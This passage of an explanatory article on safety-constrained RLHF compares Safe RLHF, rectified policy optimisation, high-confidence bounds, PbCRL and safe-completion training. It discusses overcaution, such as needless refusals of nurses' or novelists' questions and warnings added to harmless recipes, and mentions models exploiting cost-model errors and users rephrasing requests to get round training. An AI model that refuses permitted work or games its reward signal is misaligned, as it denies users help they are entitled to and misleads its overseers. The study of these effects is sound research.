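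Even so, 66.5% is not far above the 50% expected by chance. The two people who labelled the racing game in DROPJ almost always agreed about which clips were unsafe, but they only had to see whether a car had left the road, whereas these raters often had to decide which of two harmful answers was worse. The raters also found it hard at first to judge helpfulness separately from harm, and the researchers wrote two guides to explain the difference. Only 70 of about 200 candidates passed the entry test.

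### A cost whose sign marks harm

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model learns from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety verdicts, in the same way as PbCRL's cost model but without the extra margin. Harmful answers should therefore have costs above zero and harmless ones below zero. A cost of 3 corresponds to a predicted probability of 95% that the verdict is "harmful", and a cost of −3 corresponds to 5%.

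The rankings add information about severity that the verdicts lack. When Dai and colleagues used the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost instead, training reduced harm much less.

The language model then trains under a limit on its average cost, enforced by an adjustable multiplier $\lambda$. With $R$ for the reward and $C$ for the cost, each answer contributes, in essence,

$$\frac{R - \lambda C}{1+\lambda}.$$

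Reward and cost have equal weight at $\lambda = 1$, while cost has 80% of the weight at $\lambda = 4$. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

Before each of the later rounds, researchers red-teamed the latest model by trying to provoke harmful answers, then added the successful prompts to the training data. After three rounds, raters judged 2.45% of the model's answers harmful, compared with 53.08% for Alpaca-7B. Its Elo scores, based on human preferences, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual chess scale, the final model would win about 89% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

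These results cover the whole procedure, including the new prompts and labels, so they don't isolate the effect of the multiplier. The test prompts were riskier than everyday questions, which makes 2.45% more impressive, though it is still about one harmful answer in 41. The cost model also became less reliable, putting 95.6% of test answers on the correct side of zero in the first round but only 85.9% in the third. This may be because the red-teaming prompts produced more borderline answers.

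### Harmless answers that offset harmful ones

A limit on the average cost doesn't limit the number of harmful answers. Suppose a model gives 95 answers with a cost of −1 and 5 answers with a cost of 10. The average is

$$\frac{95 \times (-1) + 5 \times 10}{100} = -0.45,$$

so the model satisfies a limit of 0 although 5 of its answers are harmful. With these costs, it could give one harmful answer in 11 before reaching the limit.

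The model can also give more harmful answers without exceeding the cost limit if it becomes more cautious where caution isn't needed. If the cost of the harmless answers falls from −1 to −2, perhaps because the model adds warnings to cake recipes, up to one answer in six can be harmful. A stricter limit only reduces the problem. If harmless answers cost −5 and harmful ones 5, a limit of 0 allows half the answers to be harmful, and a limit of −3 still allows a fifth.

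Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were harmful. Further training with the average constraint didn't make it safer, but training with their own method, rectified policy optimisation, reduced the number of harmful answers.

The method replaces each cost with its positive part,

$$C^+ = \max(C, 0),$$

so a harmless answer counts as 0 however low its cost is. In the example, the average of $C^+$ is 0.5, and the 95 harmless answers can't bring it down. It reaches 0 only if no answer is harmful.

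The penalty on harmful answers grows according to the rule

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \min\big(\lambda + \alpha \times \text{average of } C^+,\ \lambda_{\max}\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the example adds 0.05 to $\lambda$ in every round. Unlike the multiplier in Safe RLHF, this one never falls. In practice, the algorithm sorts each batch of answers by the sign of their cost. Harmless answers train the model only to be more helpful, while harmful ones also train it to lower the cost.

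Peng and colleagues prove that if $\lambda$ can grow without limit, the new objective is equivalent to requiring every answer to be harmless. They cap $\lambda$ at $\lambda_{\max}$ to keep training under control, which turns the requirement into a large but finite penalty. If the cap were 5, an answer slightly over the harm threshold, with a cost of 0.1, would lose only half a point, and a more helpful wording could make up for that.

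They compared their method with Safe RLHF and SACPO, a variant of direct preference optimisation that trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Harmless according to the cost model | Harmless according to GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
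| | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| | Rectified | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Basic fine-tuning only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| | Rectified | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The Safe RLHF rows show that a low average cost can hide harmful answers. On Llama, the average cost was almost 7 points below zero, yet the cost model classified 23% of the answers as harmful.

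Rectified training produced the highest share of harmless answers in every comparison. The 96% figure is somewhat inflated, because the cost model that judged the answers also supplied the training signal, and a language model can learn to exploit its mistakes. GPT-4's ratings avoid that problem, and GPT-4 still rated the rectified method safer by a wide margin, but it judged 28% of the best model's answers harmful. GPT-4 judged answers to a partly different set of prompts, so the gap between 96% and 72% may not be due only to the cost model's errors.

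### A guarantee about the average

An average measured on a sample may be lower than the true average by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test to Safe RLHF to deal with this. They set some prompts aside and train the language model on the rest, with a stricter limit that leaves a margin for error. The trained model then answers the prompts it hasn't seen, and the researchers calculate an upper bound on its average cost:

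$$U = \bar C + t\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $\bar C$ is the average cost of the $n$ answers, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those costs, and $t$ is a number from Student's $t$-distribution that depends on the chosen confidence level. If $U$ is at or below the limit, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model. At a confidence level of 90%, the procedure has at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit.

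The guarantee doesn't prevent harmless answers from offsetting harmful ones. A thousand answers in the proportions of the earlier example have an average cost of −0.45 and a standard deviation of 2.4. The bound is

$$-0.45 + 1.28 \times \frac{2.4}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx -0.35,$$

so the model passes with 50 harmful answers. A developer could apply the same reasoning to the share of harmful answers instead. If 230 independent test answers included no harmful one, that share would be below 1% with 90% confidence.

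The proof assumes that the test answers are independent, that their average follows a normal distribution, and that users will ask the same kinds of question as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption can fail, for example when people rephrase a request to get round the model's training.

The normal distribution is a poor approximation when harm is rare and extreme. Suppose ordinary answers have a harm score of −1 and one in 10,000 scores 20,000, so the true average is about 1 and the model is unsafe. A test of 4,000 answers has a 67% chance of containing no disaster, in which case the model passes, so the chance of approving it is at least that high instead of 10%. Chittepu and colleagues mention an alternative bound that doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it requires a known range of scores.

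The limit on average cost also has no fixed relation to what raters would call harmful. Chittepu and colleagues set it at 0, but they fitted their cost model only to comparisons and left out the safety verdicts that determine where 0 falls. Adding the verdicts back would fix this without changing the statistical test.

In 30 trials with a small model and a confidence level of 90%, the procedure never returned a model that exceeded the limit. If its failure rate had been 10%, the chance of 30 successes in a row would have been about 4%. The evidence is a little weaker than this figure suggests because the researchers drew the training sets repeatedly from the same data. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated the new method's answers less harmful than those of Safe RLHF in 46 cases, more harmful in 29 and tied in 25. It rated them more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30.

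Dai and colleagues trained models on single questions and answers, but a user can also obtain something dangerous in small steps over a conversation. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the mathematics to conversations that may continue indefinitely, giving less weight to later harm. It presents two training algorithms that need no fitted reward model and proves that they approach the best policy at a known rate.

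Such algorithms can learn by trying slightly altered versions of the policy and asking people about the results. Some of those versions may be harmful even if the final model isn't. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires that, with high probability, every version run during training satisfies the harmlessness constraints. This matters most when real users supply the feedback, because they see the altered versions' answers.

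### A test of PbCRL on text

Li and colleagues also tried PbCRL, which gives unsafe examples an extra margin above the limit, on a language model. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, on Dai and colleagues' data. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to compare Llama's answers from before and after this training.

| Training | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness | Average cost |
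|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 72.5% | 60.7% | −0.57 |
| RLSF | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.10 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | −2.97 |
| PbCRL | 80.7% | 82.1% | −3.03 |

PbCRL won 5.6 percentage points more of the harmlessness comparisons than Safe RLHF and was about equally helpful. Li and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and give no margins of error. A difference of this size could easily be chance with 100 prompts but would be hard to explain as chance with 1,000.

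The two methods have almost the same average cost, so the gain in harmlessness barely shows in the quantity that the constraint controls. PbCRL may have given fewer harmful answers at the same average cost, which is what its margin is meant to achieve. Comparing the share of harmful answers from each method would test this directly. Gemini's ratings of harm may also differ from the cost model's.

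### Needless refusal

A language model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer. Critics of strong safety penalties object that these penalties teach models to refuse whatever looks risky, including a nurse's question about which dose of a drug is fatal or a novelist's question about how a poison works.

Dai and colleagues found some evidence for this when they replaced the adjustable multiplier with fixed weights on the cost. Weights of 5, 10 and 100 reduced both harm and helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but still not as good as Safe RLHF's. In Peng and colleagues' tests, Safe RLHF lowered the helpfulness score of both models.

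However, lower helpfulness doesn't prove that the refusals were needless, because refusing to explain how to become a serial killer also makes an answer less helpful. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi and colleagues, 2024), which supplied some of the prompts for Peng and colleagues' tests, provides more direct evidence of needless refusals. It found that a few hundred safety examples made models much safer, but that too many made them refuse harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones.

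One reply is that the problem comes from rewarding extra safety when an answer is already harmless. Under an average constraint, a needless refusal can lower the average cost and so allow harmful answers elsewhere. Rectified costs remove that incentive, and Peng and colleagues' models became safer and slightly more helpful. But a refusal still has zero cost under their method, so the method relies on the reward model to score it as unhelpful.

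Li and colleagues argue instead that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict less in text than speed and safety do in robotics. Their model trained on reward alone, with no penalty for harm, won 60.7% of the harmlessness comparisons with the model it started from. SACPO's results on Llama are evidence against this, since it had the largest gain in helpfulness and the smallest in safety. The amount of conflict probably depends on the prompts. The most helpful answer to a question about cooking is usually harmless, but few answers to a request for a weapon are both helpful and harmless.

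### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

Many requests fall between these extremes. A question about how burglars open a certain lock may come from a burglar or from someone who wants a better lock. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) addresses such cases with safe-completion training, which the company used for GPT-5. Earlier models learned to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. Safe-completion training is based on the safety of the answer instead, so the model can help as far as the safety rules allow.

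A grader gives each answer a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s.$$

An answer can earn helpfulness points indirectly, for example by explaining why the model won't give certain details and suggesting a safe alternative. The scores below are invented.

| Answer to the question about the lock | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Average of the two |
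|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions for opening it | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| General weakness of the lock and advice on a better one | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

As in the driving scores that multiply by a collision term, one safety failure cancels everything else. The product also gives a useless refusal only 14% of the reward for the best answer, compared with 65% under a simple average. Training with the product therefore strongly pushes a model toward the third kind of answer.

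OpenAI reports that the method made models safer, especially on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and considerably more helpful. When the models failed, the harm tended to be less severe. The researchers found this both when they compared released models and in experiments that changed only the safety training. The experiments are stronger evidence, because GPT-5 differs from its predecessors in many ways besides safety training. OpenAI sells the models it tested, and the results depend on how well its graders recognise harm.

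As with the driving scores, the product can still favour a gamble when the model can't tell whether a detail is dangerous. A model that recognises dangerous details can leave them out, so the problem is greatest in subjects where the model, or the grader that trained it, knows too little to recognise them.
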